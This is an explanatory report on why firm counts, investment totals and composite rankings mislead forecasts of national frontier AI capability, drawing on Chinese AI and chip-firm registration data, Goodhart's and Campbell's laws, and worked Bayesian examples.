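# Why firm counts and subsidy totals mislead forecasts of national AI capability

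## What forecasters count when they compare countries in AI

Countries differ widely in their ability to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments, investors and researchers try to forecast which of them will have that ability in five or ten years. Even a country's present ability is hard to judge from outside, so forecasters use indirect measures. Two of the most common are the number of AI companies in a country and the amount of money its government and investors put into them, and subsidies can raise both.

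On 2 December 2026, Wei Wei, who directs the science and technology department of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, told a conference in Beijing that the country had more than 6,600 AI enterprises and a core AI industry of more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 179 billion dollars), according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) had already reported in August that a research institute under the same ministry estimated the industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, up 40% on the year before.

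China plainly has a large AI industry by the ministry's figures, whatever definitions of "AI enterprise" and "core industry" it applies. But the count of 6,600 firms would be the same whether ten of them or none could train a model that rivals the best in the world, so a forecaster can't use it to judge whether any can.

### Capability and its stand-ins

Frontier AI capability is a country's ability to train and run models close to the best in the world. It depends on the country's few strongest developers. A thousand new firms that install chatbots for call centres would not increase it, but a single laboratory with enough chips and skilled staff can create it. Firm counts and spending totals are indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand for something nobody can observe directly. So are several other quantities that people often confuse with capability.

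One measure is adoption, the share of people or businesses that use AI. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that 61% of the population uses generative AI in Singapore, 54% in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. This doesn't mean the United States is 24th in building models, because people can use models trained in other countries.

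Industry size, meaning the money that firms make from AI or from products with some AI in them, can also be a poor guide to which country leads at the frontier. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece, ranks China first and the United States tenth in the "AI economy", but also says that the United States dominates frontier models and computing power.

Research volume is a third possible measure. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 China led the world in AI journal and conference papers and granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States. India came first in citations of conference papers. Yet American developers produced 61 of that year's "notable" machine learning models and Chinese developers 15, according to a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. These measures are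 all related to capability, since research trains the people who build models and sales help pay for the chips. But the link is loose enough that a country can rank first on one measure and tenth on another.

### Firm counts and money in published assessments

In 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published a long assessment of Chinese AI titled *How Innovative Is China in AI?* The report justifies counting firms in one sentence: the number of firms "indicates the health of a nation's ecosystem". A table then lists 1,944 AI companies in mainland China and 9,500 in the United States, using counts from the commercial database Crunchbase. It also lists investment over a decade, with $86 billion for China and $605 billion for the United States.

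ITIF also cites research that found Chinese government venture funds alone had invested in 9,623 different AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That is five times the number of Chinese AI companies in the table, and slightly more than all the American ones. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, with the second including robotics, automation, big data and much else. ITIF warns that reports define an AI firm in different ways, which makes firm counts much less useful as an indicator. A forecaster who treats them as a sign of health could conclude that China's AI sector is one-fifth as healthy as that of the United States, or about as healthy, depending on the database.

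ITIF concluded that China may well catch up, although its table of firms suggested otherwise. It relied on research output, interviews and the scores of Chinese models on a Chinese-language test. The report presents subsidies mostly as an advantage, because they reach firms that private investors overlook. It mentions vouchers for subsidised computing power from at least 16 local governments, and government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that buy shares in firms or other funds to serve policy goals. It also notes that guidance funds across industries have tended to raise less than they planned and have often failed to invest what they raised.

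Investment totals depend just as heavily on what the compiler includes. Business Data Solutions puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. It adds that the Chinese figure probably understates total spending because it excludes the state's guidance funds. Including that money would require knowing how much the funds actually spent.

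Composite rankings fold such indicators into a single score. In Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, Fattorini and colleagues compared 36 countries on 42 indicators, which they sorted into eight groups or "pillars". They first rescaled each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

They then took a weighted average of the indicators within each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars. Each default weight was the median of the weights proposed by four senior members of the team. An indicator's weight in the final score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight.

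| Indicator (2024 edition) | Share of its pillar | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|
| Newly funded AI companies | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Four measures of investment in AI companies, together | 52.4% | 12.0% |
| Notable machine learning models | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Existence of a national AI strategy | 38.5% | 4.4% |
| Computing capacity of supercomputers | 27.0% | 4.6% |

Firm counts and investment together make up about 15% of the score. None of the 42 indicators measures how well a country's models perform. The strategy indicator is yes-or-no, so a country can gain more points by publishing a strategy document (4.4) than by producing more notable models than any other country (3.7). That indicator also distinguishes less between countries each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that national strategies are spreading, especially among poorer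 countries, while a few countries still account for most advanced model development and large-scale computing.

A weight of 3.3% matters little at the top of the table, where about 30 points separated the United States from China in 2023. It can change the order lower down, where scores are closer. The United Arab Emirates was fifth with 22.72 and France sixth with 22.54. If the lowest country's count is near zero, a country whose number of newly funded AI firms rises from a quarter of the leader's to half gains roughly 0.8 points, more than four times the gap between the United Arab Emirates and France.

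The Stanford team set out to measure "vibrancy", which they define as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. They call their indicators proxies and let users change the weights. The problem is reading the ranking as a forecast of who will build the best models. The weights may also have changed since then, because *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) streamlined the set of indicators and extended the data through 2024.

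Other current rankings rely more openly on money and company formation. The Global AI Index, which the news outlet Tortoise developed and *The Observer* now publishes, scores 93 countries on 108 indicators, and one of its three pillars is investment, Taiwan News reports. Part of that pillar measures planned government spending, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*, so a budget announcement can raise a country's standing before the government spends any of the money. Alexandra Mousavizadeh of Tortoise explained the reasoning early on in *On the Global AI Index* (2020), an interview in which she called money the primary catalyst of AI activity and total investment in AI companies a leading indicator.

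The World Innovation, Technology & Services Alliance (WITSA), an industry body, goes furthest in emphasizing company formation. Its September 2026 index scores 105 economies on seven pillars, and WITSA (2026) calls the formation of AI companies the "decisive" capability because that pillar and investment correlate most closely with overall standing. This is weak evidence, because the other pillars cover inputs such as talent, data, policy and infrastructure, and rich countries tend to do well on most of them at once. No pillar measures the quality of a country's models, so the correlation doesn't show whether founding more companies would bring any country nearer the frontier.

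Two rankings of the United States and China for 2024 show how much the choice of indicators matters. Stanford's 2025 release, which uses 2024 data, gives the United States 78.60 and China 36.95, a gap of nearly 42 points, as Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports. A Chinese state institute and Peking University publish their own index, with 41 indicators covering infrastructure, research and industry. Its gap was 19.96 points for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025, according to Liu (刘, 2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, a newspaper account of its release. Both indexes put the United States first and China second, but the gap, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know, is about twice as large in Stanford's. This comparison is rough because the scales are not identical.

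### Who gains from a large number

Many of these figures reflect industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through measures such as grants, tax cuts, cheap loans and state investment. Such policy is open to capture, in which its money or rules serve firms or officials instead of its stated aim. Even without fraud, the figures can swell if the people who report them benefit from larger numbers.

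China's top leadership sets broad goals, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns them into plans and targets. Provinces and cities have considerable freedom in carrying these out, and Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, find that they do so mainly by offering AI firms subsidies, tax breaks and grants. Local governments' share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48% in 2007–2011 to 59% in 2015–2016, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta. Superiors in the Communist Party appoint local leaders and have long counted economic growth during their tenure in their favour. Local leaders also want central government money, and they compete with other provinces for companies and engineers.

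Using Chinese documents and interviews, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng found that many provinces had AI plans before Beijing issued its national plan in July 2017. Most foreign analysts had described the provinces as rushing to obey that plan. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) reports that ten provincial governments issued 11 AI plans in 2015 and seven issued nine in 2016, so 14 provinces already had 20 plans between them. All 14 issued more after the national plan appeared. Many of these continued or modified the earlier plans, and some provinces rebranded existing plans as a response to Beijing's call to gain central support for work already under way. Zeng calls this tactic "old wine in a new bottle". An observer who counted every plan after 2017 as new work would have counted some of it twice.

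Competition also shaped the targets. The State Council wanted a core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020. Shanghai promised 100 billion and Sichuan 50 billion, so two of the 31 provincial-level governments would have met the national goal by themselves. Zeng added up the targets of the 11 provinces that had published one and got 344 billion, while Nesta used its own set of local plans and got 429 billion. One widely cited estimate of the industry's actual size in 2019 was 57 billion. Zeng and Nesta both note that the line between "core" and "related" industry is blurred, which gives local statisticians wide latitude in the figures they report.

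The 2017 plan also called for an AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. By the ministry's figures, China passed that mark five years early. The plan also aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030, but a ministry can meet the industry-size target, partly by defining the industry broadly, without bringing the country any closer to AI leadership.

When a city offers money to AI companies, firms have a reason to call themselves AI companies, and they can easily do so. Zeng describes businesses that used the vagueness of the term to attract investors or obtain state subsidies, and cites a 2018 Deloitte report in which "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake. That range is more an expression of disgust than a measurement, and it depends on how much AI a firm must do to count as real. Still, it suggests that people close to the industry thought many firms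 called AI companies did little AI work.

Zeng's account of the incentives has held up better than the wider conclusion that foreigners "vastly exaggerate" how far Chinese AI had advanced. Liu reports that by 2026, downloads of Chinese models had overtaken those of American ones. Zeng had credited China's progress to private companies chasing profit, and a few such companies can do excellent work even in a country whose official totals are inflated. An inflated count is therefore a poor reason to expect either success or failure.

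Officials in other countries also like to cite large numbers and high rankings. In December 2025 Priyank Kharge, a minister in the Indian state of Karnataka, publicised India's rise to third in Stanford's ranking and credited progress in research, talent and other areas, according to Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index* (2025). India had climbed from seventh place in a single year, as Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) also reported. Seventh was India's place for 2023 in the new edition, but in the previous year's edition Fattorini and colleagues had ranked it fourth for 2023. Three of the four places India gained therefore depend on which edition supplies the starting point.

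## How much a subsidised count can tell a forecaster

Suppose a country accurately reports that its number of AI firms has doubled in two years. A forecaster may still learn almost nothing from this about the country's best models. How much the forecaster learns depends on why the firms appeared, and we can work it out with simple algebra and probability.

### Genuine firms, subsidised firms and error

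A reported count is the sum of three things:

reported count = genuine firms + firms induced by subsidy + error

Genuine firms would do AI work without any public money. Induced firms exist, or call themselves AI firms, because of public money. Error covers mistakes, out-of-date registers and differences in definition or time period, like those behind ITIF's two very different totals for China.

Let r be the correlation between the number of genuine firms and frontier capability across countries, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If the other two terms have nothing to do with capability, with genuine firms or with each other, then

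correlation of reported count with capability = r × √[V(genuine) / (V(genuine) + V(induced) + V(error))]

where V is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs from country to country. Take r = 0.6, a variance of 1 for genuine firms and 0.25 for error. Without subsidies the reported count has a correlation of 0.54 with capability, and it accounts for 29% of the variation in capability (the square of the correlation). If induced firms then add a variance of 3, the correlation drops to 0.29 and the share to 8%.

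Only the variation in induced firms matters here. If subsidies added exactly 500 firms in every country, every total would rise by 500 and the comparison would survive. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, get the same result from a general model of people who know that someone is judging them by a number. In their model

observed action = natural action + m × β × γ

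where m is how easy the number is to manipulate, β is how strongly the reward depends on it, and γ is how good the particular person or firm is at gaming it. If everyone games equally well, the observed action still reveals the natural one exactly. If they differ, the link weakens as the reward grows. With m and both variances set to 1, and gaming ability unrelated to the natural action, the correlation is 1 when there is no reward and 0.71 when β is 1. Chinese provinces and cities compete for firms with different budgets and different levels of enthusiasm, so they are unlikely to inflate their counts equally.

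### What one doubling is worth

Correlations describe many countries at once. For a forecast about one country, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It works on odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The probabilities below are illustrative. A forecaster gives a country a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, of having a frontier model within two years. Then the country's firm count doubles.

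| | No subsidies | Heavy subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a doubling if the hypothesis is true | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a doubling if it is false | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of a doubling | 3 | 1.06 |
| Estimate after a doubling | 43% | 21% |
| Estimate if the count does not double | 11% | 11% |

Without subsidies, firms mostly appear where there is talent, private money and demand, so the number of firms is three times as likely to double in a country about to reach the frontier as in one that is not. With heavy subsidies, the count will probably double in both kinds of country, so seeing it double changes the forecaster's estimate by only one percentage point.

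In the last row, a count that fails to double lowers the estimate to 11% in both cases. This rarely happens under heavy subsidies, but it is informative when it does.

Intelligence analysts call this property of evidence diagnosticity. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explains it with a medical analogy in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because many illnesses cause fever. The chapter recommends asking how probable each item of evidence would be under every hypothesis, and suggests also noting how easily someone could fake it and whether anyone has an incentive to. A subsidised firm count does badly on all three criteria.

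Often a forecaster doesn't know whether subsidies caused the growth. If heavy subsidies had a 50% chance before the count came out, the estimate after a doubling is 26%. This is closer to 21% than to 43% because a doubling is itself a sign of subsidies and raises their probability from 50% to 76%. According to *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, another chapter of Heuer's book, analysts commonly accept a doubtful report completely or reject it completely. Evidence can also keep influencing people after it has been discredited. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them random feedback on how well they had done. The participants went on believing in their supposed skill, or lack of it, after learning that the feedback was meaningless. A forecaster who moves to 43% and later hears about the subsidy may well keep an estimate above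 21%.

### One subsidy in three indicators

Forecasters usually see firm counts alongside other figures. Suppose that the number of AI firms, private investment in AI and government spending on AI all rise, and that each rise has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three are independent, meaning that none helps to predict the others once the forecaster knows whether the hypothesis is true, the ratios multiply to 8 and the estimate rises from 20% to 67%.

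But a single government fund can raise the firm count, the investment total and the spending total together by buying shares in fifty start-ups alongside private investors. If all three reflect only that subsidy, a forecaster who knows about one learns nothing from the other two, so the combined ratio is still 2 and the estimate is 33%.

Most real cases probably fall in between. The forecaster has to judge how much each further indicator adds to what he or she already knows. If the investment figure has a ratio of only 1.2 for someone who has seen the firm count, and spending has a ratio of 1.1 for someone who has seen both, the combined ratio for all three indicators is 2.64 and the estimate is 40%.

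*Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* makes the general point that many related reports may be no more informative than one. In experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people ignore the double counting when their sources overlap, so their beliefs swing too far, although the strength of the bias varied a lot from person to person. Composite rankings can double count in the same way. Stanford's index scores new AI companies and investment in them separately, and a subsidy that draws private investors into start-ups can raise both scores at once.

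### The best laboratory and the sum of all firms

Even an undistorted count of firms would be only a rough guide to frontier capability, because it includes every firm, while that capability depends on the few strongest developers.

More firms mean more chances that one of them is outstanding, but how much this helps depends on how ability varies between firms. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 firms will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,000 about 3.4, so doubling the number of firms makes the best one only slightly better.

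The number of firms matters more if ability is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Under a common heavy-tailed distribution, the Pareto with a shape parameter of 2, doubling the number of firms raises the expected ability of the best one by about 41%. This is probably the best argument for counting firms at all, but it assumes that every new firm is a fresh attempt at the same thing. A trading firm that adds "AI" to its name to qualify for a grant isn't trying to build a frontier model, so more firms like it wouldn't raise the ability of the best firm.

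A forecaster also needs to know how concentrated the chips are. A hundred firms with 1,000 chips each have as many chips as one firm with 100,000, but only the large firm can use them all in one training run. A programme that spreads its grants evenly could therefore raise the firm count while leaving the best laboratory with fewer chips and engineers than it would otherwise have. The programme might still be sensible if the aim is to get AI into ordinary businesses.

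### When subsidies go to weak industries

So far we have treated induced firms as unrelated to genuine ones. But governments often have a reason to subsidise what their country lacks. A country that can't buy the advanced chips it wants has a much stronger reason to pay for an expensive programme to make them than a country that can. A large budget may therefore be a sign that the country lacks what it is subsidising.

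Suppose country A has 1,000 genuine firms and its subsidies induce another 200, while country B has 400 genuine firms and its subsidies induce another 1,600. B reports 2,000 firms and A reports 1,200, so B ranks higher despite having fewer genuine firms. Across many countries, the reported count will be negatively correlated with the number of genuine firms if, on average, countries have more than one additional induced firm for each genuine firm fewer. Frankel and Kartik allow for this case, and give the example that online sellers who are willing to buy fake reviews may also be the ones who cut corners on quality.

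This argument depends on incentives, which can also have the opposite effect. Rich regions with good universities can afford bigger grants, and an official who wants a success to show may back firms that were going to succeed anyway. Subsidised firms are then concentrated where genuine ones are already common, and the total remains more useful as evidence of capability. A forecaster needs to know what problem the government was trying to solve before treating a big budget as a sign of strength.

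### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s the statistical relationships that central banks relied on were breaking down, and this seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he suggested, partly as a joke, that a statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

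Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed a broader law in the same decade. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort what it is meant to monitor. In a schools experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions from the final test. This invalidated the scores and damaged some of the teaching. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the same could happen in a city that subsidises AI firms. Its count of firms may be inflated, and its engineers may spend their time on grant applications.

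It helps to separate an indicator that is merely noisy from one that people manipulate. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four types of Goodhart effect, three of which bear on firm counts. In the "regressional" type, the measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal. In the "causal" type, the measure and the goal move together but the measure doesn't cause the goal, so raising the measure may achieve nothing. For example, good universities and rich investors may produce both firms and capability, and paying for more firms would supply neither the universities nor the investors. In the "adversarial" type, people game the measure.

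Ordinary noise is the easiest of these to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and recommends using Bayes' rule, the rule behind the odds arithmetic above. If a business register misses one firm in ten and nobody gains from the omissions, next year's register will probably miss about the same share, so a forecaster can learn how much to adjust the count.

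Manipulation is harder to correct for because it responds to the reward. When a city doubles its grant, the relationship between firm counts and capability changes, so the discount that a forecaster learned from earlier years is wrong. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a related failure in penalised regressions, which deliberately shrink their estimates. It shows that their predictions become biased when they are fitted to clean data and people later manipulate the inputs. In the worked example, a forecaster who learned the likelihood ratio of 3 in unsubsidised years and kept using it would forecast 43% when the correct figure was 21%.

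The highest totals may deserve the most suspicion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage from targeting a measure depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. For a firm count, the gap would be the firms induced by subsidies, plus error. If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, a very high reading still suggests that the goal is high. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, when the two are independent and the goal has twice the variance of the gap, about two-thirds of a very high reading's distance above the average reflects the goal. If only the gap is heavy-tailed, a very high reading is much more likely to come from a large gap than from a high value of the goal. In one of their examples, large gaps also tend to occur where the goal is low, as they would if subsidies went to weak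 industries. The expected value of the goal then falls towards zero as the measure rises.

We would need data to know whether this is true of national firm counts. But a change of definition can multiply a count several times over, while a country's supply of capable AI companies is unlikely to grow fivefold in a year.

Forecasters can give governments another reason to raise firm counts by including them in rankings that ministers like to publicise. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that letting more observers see a number can make it less informative for those who already used it, because more people now want it to be high.

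Officials who award money based on a count can partly correct the distortion this causes by rewarding the count less than the data seem to justify. In a numerical example from *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, officials who keep adjusting the reward to fit the latest data settle at a weight of 0.68, but they would judge more accurately if they committed to 0.59. A forecaster cannot change the reward and can only discount the count.

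### When a count is still useful

A count is most trustworthy before anyone gains from raising it. Campbell noted that people in Chicago distrusted the city's voting figures but trusted its census, though the census had far fewer safeguards. He thought they were right, because elections had always decided who got jobs and power, while little had yet depended on the census. A firm count from before the first subsidy has the same advantage. The cut-off has to be the earliest subsidy programme, national or local. Many Chinese provinces had AI plans before the national one, so a forecaster who used the national plan as the cut-off would miss the effect of subsidies on some earlier counts. Firms that expect a grant may also register before the programme is officially announced.

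Comparing counts within one scheme is safer than comparing them across schemes. If two cities offer the same grant on the same terms and check applications equally strictly, the difference between their counts may still be informative.

A count can also stay informative under heavy subsidies if entry costs strong firms less than weak ones. Frankel and Kartik point to this condition, which comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. When it holds, observers can tell the strong from the weak however large the reward. Company registration doesn't meet the condition, because it costs both about the same, usually very little. A high flat fee wouldn't meet it either, because a shell company with rich backers could pay it as easily as a laboratory could. A requirement to train a model and pass an independent test would come closer, since a good laboratory can meet it at much lower cost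 than a firm with no engineers.

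## How subsidies multiply registered companies

Registering a company is cheap, so subsidies can lead to shell entry, where people register firms in a favoured industry but do little or no work in it.

Suppose a Chinese city offers grants to chip companies. A seafood wholesaler adds "chip" to its name or to its business scope, the list of activities that a Chinese company files when it registers. A commercial data company copies the public register so that customers can search it by keyword, and its next search for chip firms finds one more. A journalist then asks for the latest total and reports a boom. Both the data company and the journalist have acted honestly, but the total includes a wholesaler that may still sell only seafood.

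In October 2020 the Financial Times reported that more than 13,000 Chinese enterprises had registered as semiconductor companies in the first nine months of the year, twice the monthly rate of 2019. Many had no experience with chips and came from sectors such as auto parts or seafood. The analyst Tarun Pathak, who quotes the report, agreed that some of this looked like a blind rush, but also saw the scale as a sign of China's long-term commitment.

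Some newcomers from other industries are real chip ventures rather than shells. *Many hands to shape China's chip dreams* (Ma, 2022) describes carmakers that had good reasons to design their own chips after a worldwide shortage. One was Geely, whose joint venture planned to produce an advanced chip for cars that year. A company register doesn't distinguish such a venture from the wholesaler's.

### Five counts of chip firms

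The best-known series on chip firms comes from Qichacha, a Chinese business data company. It includes firms that use the Chinese word for "chip" in their registered names, brands or operations, according to Cao's 2022 South China Morning Post article *Tech war*. China gained 1,272 chip-related firms in 2011, 7,715 in 2019 and 22,800 in 2020, CnTechPost's *China adds 8,679 new chip-related firms in Q1* reports. Another 15,700 registered between January and May 2021, more than three times as many as in the same months of 2020. *New Chinese semiconductor firms have tripled in 2021* (Ye, 2021) presented that figure as new evidence of China's determination to make its own chips. The total for all of 2021 was 47,400.

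A late surge in registrations would reconcile the figures of 13,000 for the first nine months of 2020 and 22,800 for the full year. Registrations would have had to average about 3,300 a month in the last quarter, and Qichacha counted almost 2,900 a month in the next quarter.

*China Adds 60,000 New Chip Firms In 2020 For 22% Annual Growth* (Zafar, 2020) gives a different count of that year's new chip firms, probably because it relies on a different definition. It used data from Qichacha's rival Tianyancha, which listed 244,000 chip firms that December, compared with Qichacha's 74,100 the following spring. About 85% of Tianyancha's firms were in software and information services, wholesale, or scientific research. Some of these could be real chip designers, whose work resembles software more than manufacturing, but the wholesalers presumably just buy and sell chips. Only 20,000 of the 244,000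 firms held patents, and about 60% had registered capital of no more than 5 million yuan (roughly $750,000).

The two companies also disagreed about the trend. Qichacha counted a 195% rise in new registrations in 2020, while Zafar gives a rise of 22%. A forecaster who ignored the totals and asked only whether growth was speeding up would still have got very different answers from the two figures.

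An industry association's count is much lower. Ma reports that, according to Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, China had 2,810 chip design firms in 2021, up 27%, or about 600, from the year before. Qichacha found 47,400 new chip-related companies that year, nearly 80 for each additional design firm. The ratio doesn't measure fraud, because the association left out factories, equipment makers, materials suppliers and dealers, and its increase is net of closures. But a forecaster interested in who can design chips should start from the association's count rather than Qichacha's.

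The national totals can't show how many of the registrations subsidies caused, because three causes were at work at the same time. Ye points to generous state support, CnTechPost to the global chip shortage, and Zafar to American sanctions on the technology company Huawei, which sent investors looking for domestic suppliers. To isolate the effect of subsidies, a researcher would have to compare cities that offered different grants, or the same city before and after a grant began.

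### Entry without exit

Counts of new registrations do not subtract the firms that close. Qichacha recorded 1,397 closures of chip-related firms in 2020, 3,420 in 2021 and 3,470 in the first eight months of 2022, according to Cao. TrendForce's *Over 14,000 Chinese Chip Firms Reportedly Shut down in 2024* (2024), citing Chinese-language media, gives 10,900 closures for 2023 and 14,648 for 2024 up to 5 December.

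| Year | New chip-related firms | Closures | Closures per 100 new firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 23,100 | 1,397 | 6 |
| 2021 | 47,400 | 3,420 | 7 |
| 2023 | about 66,000 | 10,900 | 17 |
| 2024 (to early December) | 52,401 | 14,648 | 28 |

The figure for new firms in 2020 is 300 higher here than in CnTechPost's article because it comes from Cao, who wrote later. Small revisions are normal in a live database, for example when an older company adds the keyword. The figures for 2023 and 2024 passed through several news outlets and may follow a different definition.

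If the definitions are similar, the industry expanded more slowly in 2024 than in 2021, gaining about 38,000 firms after closures, compared with 44,000 in 2021. Gross entry gives the opposite impression because more firms registered in 2024.

Net figures are better but still overstate the number of active firms. A shell company with no staff can stay on the register for years after collecting its grant, and it is counted until someone removes it.

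The number of closures also depends on how many firms exist. The number of chip firms in China had multiplied since 2019, so closures would have reached a record in 2022 even if each firm was no more likely to close than before. This makes it easy to overinterpret the record, which Cao's article presents as a sign that China's drive for self-sufficiency was sputtering.

A closure also does not show that a firm was a sham. Cao and TrendForce give many ordinary reasons for closing, including weak consumer spending during the pandemic, disappointing sales to car and factory customers, American export controls, and investors who stopped funding start-ups with little prospect of profit. These pressures can ruin an honest company with good engineers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new firms are shells, and that 30% of shells and 20% of honest firms close within two years. Learning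 that a firm has closed then raises the probability that it was a shell from 50% to only 60%. It would be more useful to know whether the firm ever employed engineers, won a customer or sent a design to a factory.

Zeng reports that 336 Chinese technology start-ups shut down in 2019, when total financing for the country's AI industry fell by about 35%. A funding shortage like that can close promising firms as well as weak ones.

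### What counts as an AI firm

The boundaries of AI are vaguer than those of the chip industry, whose firms share a physical product. Counts of Chinese AI firms differ by a factor of several hundred.

The ministry's figure of more than 6,600 enterprises matches a June 2026 count by its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. China Daily (2026) reports that the institute put China's share of the world's AI companies at 15%. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, had put the number of enterprises at more than 6,200 for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

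The institute divides the industry into infrastructure, models and frameworks, and applications. In 2025, applications made up 55% of the industry and infrastructure 38%, leaving about 7% for models and frameworks. These are presumably shares of the industry's value, not of its number of firms, but they suggest that building models is a small part of what the ministry counts.

The largest count, about 1.4 million AI firms, comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, a 2024 paper by the economists Beraja, Peng and colleagues. They searched more than 80 million registration records for keywords in companies' business scopes. The keywords included "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so a company that installs conveyor belts could be counted. The records include branches, and they go back four decades, so some of the firms may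 no longer exist.

Counting firms this broadly suited the study's purpose, which was to compare government and private venture capital across the whole sector, including how the funded firms grew afterwards. ITIF's figure of 9,623 AI firms with government investment comes from this study and is nearly 50% higher than the ministry's count of AI enterprises in 2026. Either many of the funded firms had closed by then or the ministry's institute wouldn't count them as AI companies, and probably both are true.

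| Who counted | What a firm needed to be included | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues, to 2023 | An AI-related keyword in its business scope | about 1.4 million |
| Beraja and colleagues, 2000–2023 | A keyword and money from a government fund | 9,623 |
| The ministry, 2026 | A place in the official count of AI enterprises | more than 6,600 |
| Trivium China, April 2025 | A generative AI tool in public use | about 2,000 |
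| Trivium China, April 2025 | A generative AI tool for other businesses to build on | about 650 |

The last two rows come from China's generative AI registry. Companies must file generative AI tools intended for the public with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which publishes the filings. In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the research firm Trivium China analysed all 3,739 tools registered by April 2025. They belonged to 2,353 named companies, which Trivium rounded down to about 2,000 because large groups file through several subsidiaries. Only about 650 had registered a tool that other developers could build on, which Trivium's analyst took as a rough sign of more advanced work.

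The registry is a much better starting point than a keyword search, because each entry represents a product. But the number of entries a company has is a poor guide to its skill, since it mostly reflects how many apps and subsidiaries the company has. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, including a customer-service chatbot for a shopping site, a program that writes up the minutes of video calls and another that generates videos of people dancing. DeepSeek, the start-up whose model had surprised foreign observers a few months earlier, had three. IKEA and the company that runs KFC in China each had one.

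Trivium's analyst still thought that strong competition among so many companies made a DeepSeek "more of an inevitability than an anomaly". The argument that more attempts make an outstanding one more likely is more convincing for the 650 firms than for the 6,600, because a larger share of the 650 were attempting something similar. But the analyst was reasoning in hindsight from one success, which can't show how much the number of competitors mattered.

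Local governments now pay for registry entries too. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian studied more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 and found that dozens of cities offer a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. That is more than the roughly $535,000 the start-up MiniMax reported spending on rented computing power to train its M1 model.

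Many local governments then cite the number of models filed in their area as evidence of innovation, and Qian warns against reading it that way. The places with the biggest rewards have the most filings, but they also have the most talent and money, so this pattern alone doesn't show how many filings the rewards produced.

A filing is harder to obtain than a keyword because the regulator's review usually takes two to five months. But the system exists to monitor AI's effects on public opinion and social stability, so approval doesn't prove technical strength. The registry also misses much frontier progress. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, and few developers file their updates.

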